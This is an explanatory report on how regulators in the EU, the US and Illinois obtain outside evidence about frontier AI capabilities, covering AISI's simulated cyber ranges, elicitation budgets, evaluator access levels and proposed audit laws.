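# Third-party auditors and the evidence they give regulators about AI capabilities

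## Why a regulator would ask outsiders what an AI model can do

Third-party evaluation of AI models means having people or organisations that neither built a model nor belong to the government find out what it can do. It mostly concerns the most capable general-purpose systems, or "frontier" models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series. Researchers and governments fear that such models could help someone break into computer networks or make biological weapons. Company policies, and increasingly laws, impose duties on developers whose models have such capabilities, so somebody has to judge whether a given model has them. A regulator with that job can draw on the developer's own tests, tests by the regulator's staff, and the work of outside evaluators.

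### What it takes to show that a model can do something

An AI model's abilities are harder to measure than the weight of a bag of flour or a firm's cash balance. A regulator can put the flour on a scale and an accountant can ask the firm's bank, and any other competent person who checks will get the same answer. But competent testers may disagree about whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack on a company's network with no human help, because the result can depend on how hard they look.

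The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test how well AI models can hack. The full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. A real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines, which ordinary hacking puzzles don't capture because they test one skill at a time.

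A *capability* is something a model can do when a competent person prompts it, equips it or trains it further, whether or not it does so by default. A language model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a *harness*, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and it covers the harness, the instructions and the amount of computing the tester pays for. AISI ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, through the 32-step attack and a second simulation of an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved results by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, and the operator needed no special skill to get them. The results of a test that stopped at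 10 million tokens would therefore have reflected the budget as well as the model's ability.

A model can also change while keeping the same name. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish the 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished them in 6 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it.

Letting a model attack a real company would be dangerous, so testers use a *proxy task*, a safe or measurable task that stands in for the dangerous one. "The Last Ones" is a relatively easy proxy because its designers made the network vulnerable on purpose. AISI then spent five months on a harder proxy, "Zero Energy", which has proper defences and no deliberate vulnerabilities. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break it. In December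 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Such a result can be misread in two ways. A *false positive* is a report that a model has a capability it lacks, and a *false negative* is a report that it lacks one it has. Zero Energy gives grounds to worry about both. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so they began from what AISI called "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The range also had no security team watching it, and its builders had switched off one of Windows's own protections for technical reasons, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).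 The test therefore doesn't show that these models can break into a well-run company from outside. AISI also regards its results as a floor, because a better harness, a larger budget or a human steering the model could improve them. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes show that it can do this task in this setting, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that it failed with the harness and budget it had.

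To turn a finding into a duty, somebody must also set a *capability threshold*, a stated level of ability at which a rule or safeguard takes effect. OpenAI's safety policy has one for cyberattacks. A model counts as "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. This wording leaves unclear how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be. In August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI could say only that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the threshold. The next month, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside evaluator Irregular, found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's December result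 for the same model seems to suggest the opposite. The two results may well be compatible, since the targets differed and one target had a faulty router, but an agency that had read only one of the results would have formed a rather different view of the model. AISI had warned in spring 2026 against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

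### What the developer knows, and what it does not

A regulator starts out knowing less than the developer, which has the model, its training records and the results of every internal test. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) calls good governance of AI "in part an information problem". One reason the developer's account cannot solve that problem, according to the paper, is that developers may misrepresent what they know. It gives the example of tobacco companies, which for about fifty years concealed data showing that their products were harmful.

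The other reason is that the developer may not know what its model can do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, call this the unexpected capabilities problem. They argue that particular skills sometimes improve suddenly as models grow, though they acknowledge that other researchers dispute this. Less controversially, a general-purpose model might be good at far more tasks than anyone could test. Users also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. For example, telling a model to reason step by step improved its problem-solving, as did giving it a calculator and a search engine. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that some of what a model can do comes to light only after a million people have used it.

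So a developer's honesty would not be enough. A financial auditor mainly checks that people who know a number report it truthfully. Someone investigating an AI capability has to look for it, possibly where the developer never looked or preferred not to. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that outsiders doing this work resemble scientists more than auditors. Outsiders can also predict results wrongly, as AISI did with its own test.

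### Three sources of evidence

The three sources differ in what they know, what they can reach, whom they answer to and how fast they can move.

| Source | Expertise | Access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests | Deep knowledge of its own model; sometimes thin on specialist dangers | Complete | Least: the developer gains from a release | Fastest; can test during training |
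| Agency staff | Strong on classified subjects; AI specialists hard to hire and keep | Whatever law or agreement provides | High with respect to the developer | Slow to build up |
| Outside evaluators | Specialised, often with experience of several developers; uneven | Usually little more than a customer has | Varies with who selects and pays them | Can grow faster than a government team, but must often wait for access |

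Even advocates of outside scrutiny agree that developers' tests are indispensable. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says internal teams know their systems and development processes in depth but may lack the data or expertise for highly specialised or classified subjects. Developers also have a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early so that a product can ship on time.

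Brundage and colleagues argue that a regulator should not leave audits to its own staff, because most governments struggle to recruit and keep specialists and to match the pace of the industry, and because no single institution should hold all the power over AI oversight. They want private auditors to do most of the work while public authorities set standards and punish negligence. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) favor a larger role for the state. They compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in high-risk industries and found that public bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, checking was costly, risks were uncertain and people outside the industry could be harmed. In aviation, officials design the audit, collect the evidence and assess it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and assess the evidence,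 and officials assess the auditors. Based on this pattern, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals. These bodies might need hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction. Private firms could handle black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs. Stein and colleagues note that they recorded who audits in each industry but did not measure whether the auditing worked.

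The record so far does not settle the argument. AISI shows that a government can assemble a competent team. TechInformed reported that American and British government testers jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which finished "The Last Ones" in one of 10 attempts. But AISI had help from SpecterOps, an American security company, in building Zero Energy. Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors, and as evidence that outside scrutiny works they cite problems that the British and American government institutes found before release and developers then fixed. Those cases are a good reason to have someone other than the developer test a model, but they provide little evidence about private firms in particular. Brundage and colleagues also report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, worked under confidential, one-off contracts, and depended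 on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. An agency that turns to outsiders for their independence therefore has to check that they are independent of developers.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

The word "audit" covers two jobs that an agency has reason to separate. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses it for both testing AI systems and checking compliance with regulations, and Stein and colleagues also include exploratory tests. Brundage and colleagues usefully distinguish *verification*, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, from *evaluation*, which measures or describes the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it.

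A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while a compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised or what the law requires. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model on a simulated network attack and to restrict any model that succeeds. An auditor finds that the company tested the right version before release and that the model could not complete the attack, so the company kept its promise. But if the company used a clumsy test harness and a tenth of the computing that a determined attacker would buy, the model may still be able to carry out the attack. An evaluator may also find a dangerous ability in a model whose developer broke no promise. An agency needs the evaluation to decide whether to restrict the model, and the audit to decide whether to penalize the company.

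The Frontier Model Forum, whose account doesn't cover regulatory compliance, describes "confirmatory" assessments in which an outsider reviews the developer's own tests. The reviewer might ask, for instance, whether a hacking exercise measures skill at attacking or skill at puzzles. Such a review can expose a bad test, but someone still has to run a good test to find out what the model can do.

### Where the idea came from

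The proposal took shape in 2023, when outsiders had done very little testing. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers must be able to identify dangerous capabilities, and that evaluation results should inform policymakers as well as decisions about training and release. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* called for assessments by outside experts with enough skill, access and time, whose findings would be published or go to a regulator. It also warned that shallow audits could create false assurance.

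By November 2023, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues could cite some official interest in outside scrutiny. Britain had set up a task force with £100 million, 15 companies had signed voluntary White House commitments that called for outsiders to attack their models to find flaws, and the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act called for independent experts. Their paper set out six requirements for outside scrutiny: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. It recommended at least six months of scrutiny before release. Apollo Research, which intended to do such work itself, added in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, also from 2023, that auditors' recommendations need a regulator's authority behind them.

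In 2024 attention moved to who should do the testing, the subject of Stein and colleagues' comparison, and whether those testers had the necessary skills. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts and found that most supported outside assessment. Several, however, doubted that evaluation firms had the expertise, especially on chemical and biological weapons, or feared that the firms would become "rubber stamps". These early arguments relied heavily on analogies with aviation, medicines and finance. The analogies give good reason not to trust a manufacturer's word, but they are less helpful when the manufacturer does not fully know what its product does.

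### From appointment to decision

An outsider's finding passes through six stages before it affects anyone, and it can go wrong at each.

1. *Appointment.* Someone selects and pays the evaluator, and a developer that does both can choose a lenient one.
2. *Access.* The evaluator receives some version of the model for some length of time, which may be the wrong version or too short a time.
3. *Elicitation.* The evaluator tries to draw out the ability, and may lack the skill or the budget to succeed.
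4. *Report.* The evaluator writes up the result, and a contract or a wish for repeat business may keep the awkward parts out.
5. *Weighing.* The agency judges what the result implies about the real danger, and may take a failed attempt for proof of inability or a success on a proxy for proof of a threat.
6. *Decision.* The agency acts or holds back, and it can do either too late, or have no legal power to do what the evidence calls for.

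Mistakes made at the early stages are hard to spot at the later ones. An official who reads that a model "did not complete the network attack" cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or the evaluator ran out of tokens, unless the report also gives the model version, the harness, the budget and the number of attempts.

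## How an agency comes to appoint an outside evaluator

Under the European Union's AI Act, the regulator can choose an outside evaluator and order the developer to give it access. Illinois has told developers to hire their own auditor, and a bill before the US Congress would do the same nationally. The US federal government has so far relied mostly on its own staff, who test models that developers agree to hand over. Who chooses the evaluator affects both its independence and what it examines. An auditor hired by the developer mainly checks how the company manages risk, and need not find out what the model can do.

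### What sets off a European evaluation

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The current text of the law, on the Commission's *Article 92* page, gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. It may do so to check whether a developer is meeting its obligations, if the documents the Commission has already demanded are not enough to tell. Even when nobody suspects the developer of breaking a rule, it may also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the Union.

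In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. Article 92 sets no timetable for these evaluations and does not require one before a model goes on sale. If a developer's paperwork is in order and nobody has complained about its model, an expert appointed under Article 92 might never evaluate it.

Somebody therefore has to raise a suspicion. The Act gives one example, a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members in June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's rules.

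If some panel members read AISI's results for a new model and conclude that criminals could use the model against hospitals in several countries, they can draft an alert on their own initiative. They need a simple majority of the panel to issue it, which is 31 votes when the panel is full. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act or to close the alert, and it can delay the start of that period by asking for more information.

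The harder part for the panel may be getting evidence. Its members have no right of their own to examine an unreleased model. The member who leads one of the panel's tasks can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a developer, but a third of the panel must first agree, and the member must show in the request that the task would fail without the documents. The AI Office may still refuse. The panel will probably rely on published results and on whatever its members can learn as ordinary customers, so its alerts are likely to concern models already on sale. The AI Office can also open an evaluation without waiting for the panel, in response to a news report or a tip from another government.

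### The access decision

Before it demands access to the model, the AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This could make an evaluation unnecessary if the developer has already tested the point at issue and can show how it did so, but the developer also learns what the AI Office is worried about.

The Commission then adopts a formal decision requesting access, which must state its legal basis, its reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, also requires the decision to list the technical means and components the developer must provide. These can include everything the developer's own employees can access. The decision may also set minimum technical standards, such as how fast the model must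 respond and how many requests it must handle.

Those standards can affect the finding. An evaluator with a slow or rationed connection might be unable to use a large token budget before the deadline, and would then understate the model's capabilities. The regulation has no standard deadline. The Commission sets one in each decision and may extend it if the developer gives good reasons.

In December 2026 the panel was six months old and the regulation on evaluations was four months old, so there is little record of how long the steps take or how often developers resist them.

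### Where the Commission finds its experts

The European Commission may evaluate a model with its own staff or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. It ordinarily finds these experts through a public call for expressions of interest, which sets out the selection criteria. The Commission may turn the results into a standing list and later appoint experts from it without another competition. It may also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the work under the EU's general procurement rules.

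A standing list lets an agency do the slow part of selection before the need is urgent. Appointing a panel member should also be quick, since the European Commission has already vetted everyone on the panel. But panel members serve as individuals and may not delegate their responsibilities. A serious test of hacking ability, such as AISI's Zero Energy, takes engineers, computing and a simulated network to attack. A single professor could say whether such a test was well designed, but could hardly run it alone. The Commission seems to expect organisations to apply as well, since its rules on an expert's independence mention ownership, management and personnel. For a large and lengthy test, hiring a specialised company through procurement may be the most realistic option, if the Commission starts early enough.

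Nationality rules also limit the panel's expertise. At least four-fifths of its members must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which leaves at most 12 of the 60 places for everyone else, including Americans and Britons. Each eligible European country gets between one and three members if it has suitable applicants. These rules have decent political reasons behind them, since the panel serves 27 governments and its alerts can cost a company a great deal. But AISI is British, and the developers whose models it has tested are mostly American, so many people with experience of this work must compete for those 12 places. The regulation on evaluations has no nationality rule for experts chosen through a public call or a procurement contract, so the Commission can recruit them from other countries when it needs to.

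A panel member who takes on an evaluation has two jobs that can conflict, and the rules deal with only one side of the conflict. Under the panel's regulation, the Commission must consider whether the evaluation would compromise the member's current work for the panel and, if so, hand that work to a colleague. The greater danger seems to be that the panel work will bias the evaluation, because a member who argued for an alert may want to prove the alert right. General duties of impartiality apply, but neither regulation expressly stops that member from doing the evaluation, so a careful official would appoint someone else.

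It is also unclear how the experts get paid. The panel's regulation provides pay for particular tasks that the AI Office asks the panel to do, but these do not include Article 92 evaluations. The regulation on evaluations has no clause on pay. The Commission would pay under a procurement contract, and presumably in the other cases too, since the experts act on its behalf.

### Objecting to an expert, and removing one

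The developer has no veto. It may send the Commission "reasoned observations" arguing that an expert lacks the required skill, independence or objectivity. It can do this once the Commission has appointed the expert, and nothing in the regulation suspends the evaluation in the meantime. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the developer's point. (The clause cites the wrong paragraph for the observations, a slip that some developer's lawyer may eventually try to use.)

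The Commission may also dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information, or whose circumstances change in a way that casts serious doubt on the expert's independence. For example, an evaluator could lose the appointment by signing a contract with a rival developer halfway through the work. Serious doubt is enough when circumstances change, but a developer that complains about a connection that existed from the beginning has to supply something close to proof.

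There is a reasonable case for making objections difficult. A developer facing an unwelcome test has a strong motive to attack the evaluator, and if each objection stopped the work, the model could stay on the market for months while officials argued about the evaluator's qualifications. But a developer with a fair complaint may have to accept a poor evaluator and contest the findings later, when the Commission proposes a fine. The regulation also has no provision for the work of an evaluator whom the Commission dismisses, so officials would have to decide whether to keep the results, repeat the tests or start again.

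### Testing by agreement in Washington

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

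Everything the developer does under the order is voluntary. The developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered one. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may help to choose those partners. This early release is meant to let partners such as operators of critical infrastructure use the model to strengthen their defences before attackers obtain anything similar. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

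The government and the industry had bargained over the 30-day maximum. An unsigned draft from May allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Anderljung and colleagues had recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny. A month may be long enough to run tests that the testers have already built and tried on earlier models, but it would be far too short to design a new test for an unexpected ability.

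Outsiders cannot easily judge the process. When the administration finished the voluntary framework in August, a White House official confirmed this but gave no details of the contents, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Some secrecy makes sense, because publishing a test of hacking ability could give attackers ideas and would let developers train their models to pass. But secrecy also means few people can notice a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess models before the agencies decide.

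These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and developers do not fund them. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be well placed to resist pressure from a developer but less well placed to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong. Using them still seems better than having no outside check, particularly for technical errors, which a contractor can point out without much courage.

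CAISSI, a civilian federal centre formerly called CAISI, also tests models by voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A company that broke the accord would suffer embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but the accord has no legal force, so no agency can rely on it to choose the auditor or to demand the auditor's report.

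### Illinois makes the developer hire an auditor

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) creates an enforceable duty to arrange audits, though the duty is narrower than the word "audit" might suggest. The governor signed the law in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit duty applies to companies that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

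Such a company must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, for instance by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Once a year the company must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the law's requirements on the framework and related reports. The company chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

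The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any important departures and assesses the company's internal controls. No provision requires the auditor to test a model. The law addresses capability testing indirectly, by requiring the company's framework to describe how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it uses third parties to assess the risks. The company must then follow its framework, and the auditor checks whether it did.

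This gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that wrote a modest framework and kept to it would get a clean report, while one that promised ten difficult tests and ran nine would have to explain the deviation in public. The law partly counters this incentive. The framework must explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, and anyone can read it and compare it with a competitor's. As standards for capability tests become more definite, a thin framework will be harder to defend. In 2028, though, auditors will probably still judge a company mainly against a document it wrote itself.

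The report goes first to the company. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may keep its redactions. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments.

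### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, contains two separate checks by outsiders. One is an annual compliance audit that closely follows the Illinois text. It would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. As in Illinois, the developer would hire the auditor, who would check the company against its own framework and would not have to test a model. Unlike in Illinois, a federal official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could no longer decide for itself how little to include.

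That official would hold a new post, Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and would also run the second check. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to retain an "independent verification organization" with a federal licence. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan naming the benchmarks, measures and methods it would use. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence if the organisation departed materially from its plan or its methods became obsolete.

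The Under Secretary could also revoke the licence if a model that the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. Because the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, the fear of losing the licence would have to provide most of the deterrence that the fear of being sued provides in other professions.

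The process would run as follows.

1. The developer chooses a verifier from those with licences. It has a year to do so from the date when the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client.
2. The verifier assesses the company continuously and reports at least every six months. The report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first.
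3. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier has a further seven to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its own account, together with the verifier's opinion.

If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order and 90 under a final one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In less urgent cases, the bill as introduced penalizes a developer that fails to answer the verifier's report, but not one that answers but declines the advice. The Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory.

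Whether the verifier would have to test capabilities is less clear than in Illinois. Its task is to judge whether the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. The bill does not explicitly require the verifier to test a model. But it is hard to see how a verifier could weigh those benefits and risks without knowing what the model can do, and it must issue a new report within seven days if it finds that new capabilities have overturned an earlier conclusion. The bill would give it access to the company's systems as well as its documents. The Under Secretary could make capability tests a minimum requirement for assessments, or refuse a licence to any applicant whose plan had none. The Under Secretary could also accept a verifier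 that mostly read the developer's own results.

The bill also comes close to letting the agency appoint an evaluator. At any time, the Under Secretary could require a developer to obtain an extra assessment, or require "a licensed" verifier to prepare one, to reproduce or validate earlier findings. The wording seems to let the Under Secretary choose a different verifier from the developer's. If the Under Secretary used that power regularly, it would worry a lenient verifier more than any declaration of independence would. The bill has no rule about when a developer may drop a verifier that it finds too strict, although the regulations on conflicts of interest might supply one.

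| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | What is examined | Who receives the result | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 92 | The Commission | Not stated; presumably the Commission | The model, for compliance or for systemic risk | The Commission | Fines or restrictions |
| US, Executive Order 14409 | No outsider; developers volunteer and the NSA's director decides | The federal government | Hacking ability | The government, which may share it with developers | "Covered" status and early government access |
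| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Compliance with the law and the company's framework | The developer; the public and state officials get a redacted copy | Civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | The developer | Compliance with the company's framework | The developer; the public and officials get a redacted copy | Penalties of up to $1 million a day per violation |
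| FRONTIER Act, verifier | The developer, from licensed organisations | Presumably the developer, under rules still to be written | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | The Under Secretary and the developer together; the public gets a redacted copy | Recommended corrections, daily penalties for not responding, or an emergency order |

### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act is not law, and its text is changing. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action in early September. That month OpenAI supported the bill's independent audits, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

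The main dispute is over the bill's limits on state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's office named the Illinois law as one of the laws it had in mind. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text had not yet appeared. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) describes a debate in Washington on 1 December at which Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, still argued for a single national rule.

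Time is also short. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January must start again in the next one, where Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers. They may prefer a different text. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure that would also leave states free to go further.

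The Illinois Act lets a developer comply by meeting federal requirements instead, if the state's emergency management agency finds that those requirements include independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Unless Congress passes a federal law requiring audits sooner, the first compulsory audits under any of these American texts will take place in Illinois in 2028.

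## What evaluators may see and what they may report

The developer controls most of what an appointed evaluator can learn. An evaluator with only a customer's access may miss a capability that one of the company's engineers could quickly demonstrate. Broader access may reveal the capability, but the contract may still let the developer remove it from the report. Access and publication require separate permissions, and in 2026 Anthropic in particular granted access much more freely than it allowed publication.

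### Kinds of access and the mistakes they prevent

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. The scheme draws on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. The paper gives reasons to expect each kind of access to help, but it doesn't measure how much. The table lists the main kinds and also includes interviews, because they mattered a good deal in 2026.

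| What the evaluator gets | False negative it helps to remove | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the model before release | Learning of an ability only after the public has it | Little |
| A version without safeguards | Taking a refusal for inability | Misuse of an unguarded model |
| The model's raw reasoning | Taking weak effort for inability | Exposure of how the model works |
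| Probabilities of possible answers | Missing an ability that shows itself rarely | Clues to the model's size and design |
| Further training | Missing an ability that safety training has suppressed | Leaks of methods for undoing safeguards |
| Weights and internal activity | Missing behaviour that no prompt brings out | Theft or reconstruction of the model |
| Documents | Testing the wrong topics, or with a worse harness than the developer's | Loss of trade secrets |
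| Interviews with staff | Overlooking a result that nobody wrote up | Loss of trade secrets, and staff time |
| Time | Taking a broken test for a failed model | A delayed release |

The first three rows are all black-box access, but they differ more than the shared name suggests. If an evaluator asks the commercial version of a model how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the model will probably refuse, or a separate filter will block the question. The evaluator then learns about the safeguards but not what the model knows about pathogens. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse, avoids this problem.

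Seeing the probability a model assigns to each word is part of what Charnock and colleagues call grey-box access, a limited view of the model's insides. If a model would answer a dangerous question correctly once in a thousand tries, an evaluator who asks a hundred times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the right answer. An evaluator who can read the probabilities may be able to detect that answer even if the model never produces it. This works best for short answers, because a longer task, such as a network attack with 32 steps, can succeed in many ways, and no single probability captures them all.

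Further training by an evaluator matters most when an attacker could also train the model, as with a model whose weights anyone can download. White-box access, the deepest kind, lets an evaluator see the model's internal activity and its gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust a model). The evaluator can then alter the model's internal states directly and look for abilities that questions alone would not reveal.

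Information about a model can be as useful as access to it. An evaluator can use a breakdown of the training data to see which dangerous subjects the model has probably learned, and a description of the developer's test harness to judge whether its own is any good. Developers often provide less detail than this. OpenAI once gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is better than nothing, but METR could not use it to check whether OpenAI's tests were sound.

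Time is the most obvious constraint. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that break. More time also has a drawback, because a developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days and release a different version from the one tested.

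The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. AL1, the lowest, is black-box access with minimal information, and might be enough for a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is significantly more capable than the last one. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step-change in ability or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. The choice of level therefore depends partly on the size of the jump in ability, which the evaluation is supposed to measure. A developer that wrongly believes it has made a minor update will offer the evaluator the access least likely to reveal the mistake.

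### Whether more effort can replace access

Developers resist giving evaluators deep access to their models. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho tested whether an evaluator could compensate for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They simulated three audits, in each of which the auditor was a *probe*, a small neural network that learned to answer one question about another model. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it got and how large it was. They ran each combination 64 times and plotted which combinations did equally well. If a probe with little access and many queries did as well as one with much access and few queries, then access and queries could substitute for each other.

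Access began with the model's final answer, then extended to the numerical scores or probabilities behind it, and then to the model's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), starting with the layer nearest the output.

The first audit measured unfairness. A classifier *f* makes yes-or-no predictions about people in two groups, and the fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for them:

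Δ = | E[ f(x) | A = 1 ] − E[ f(x) | A = 0 ] |

Here *x* is a person's data and *A* marks the group. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. For the larger probes, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the final answers alone were enough for a fairly accurate estimate. This is expected, since the gap is an average of final answers.

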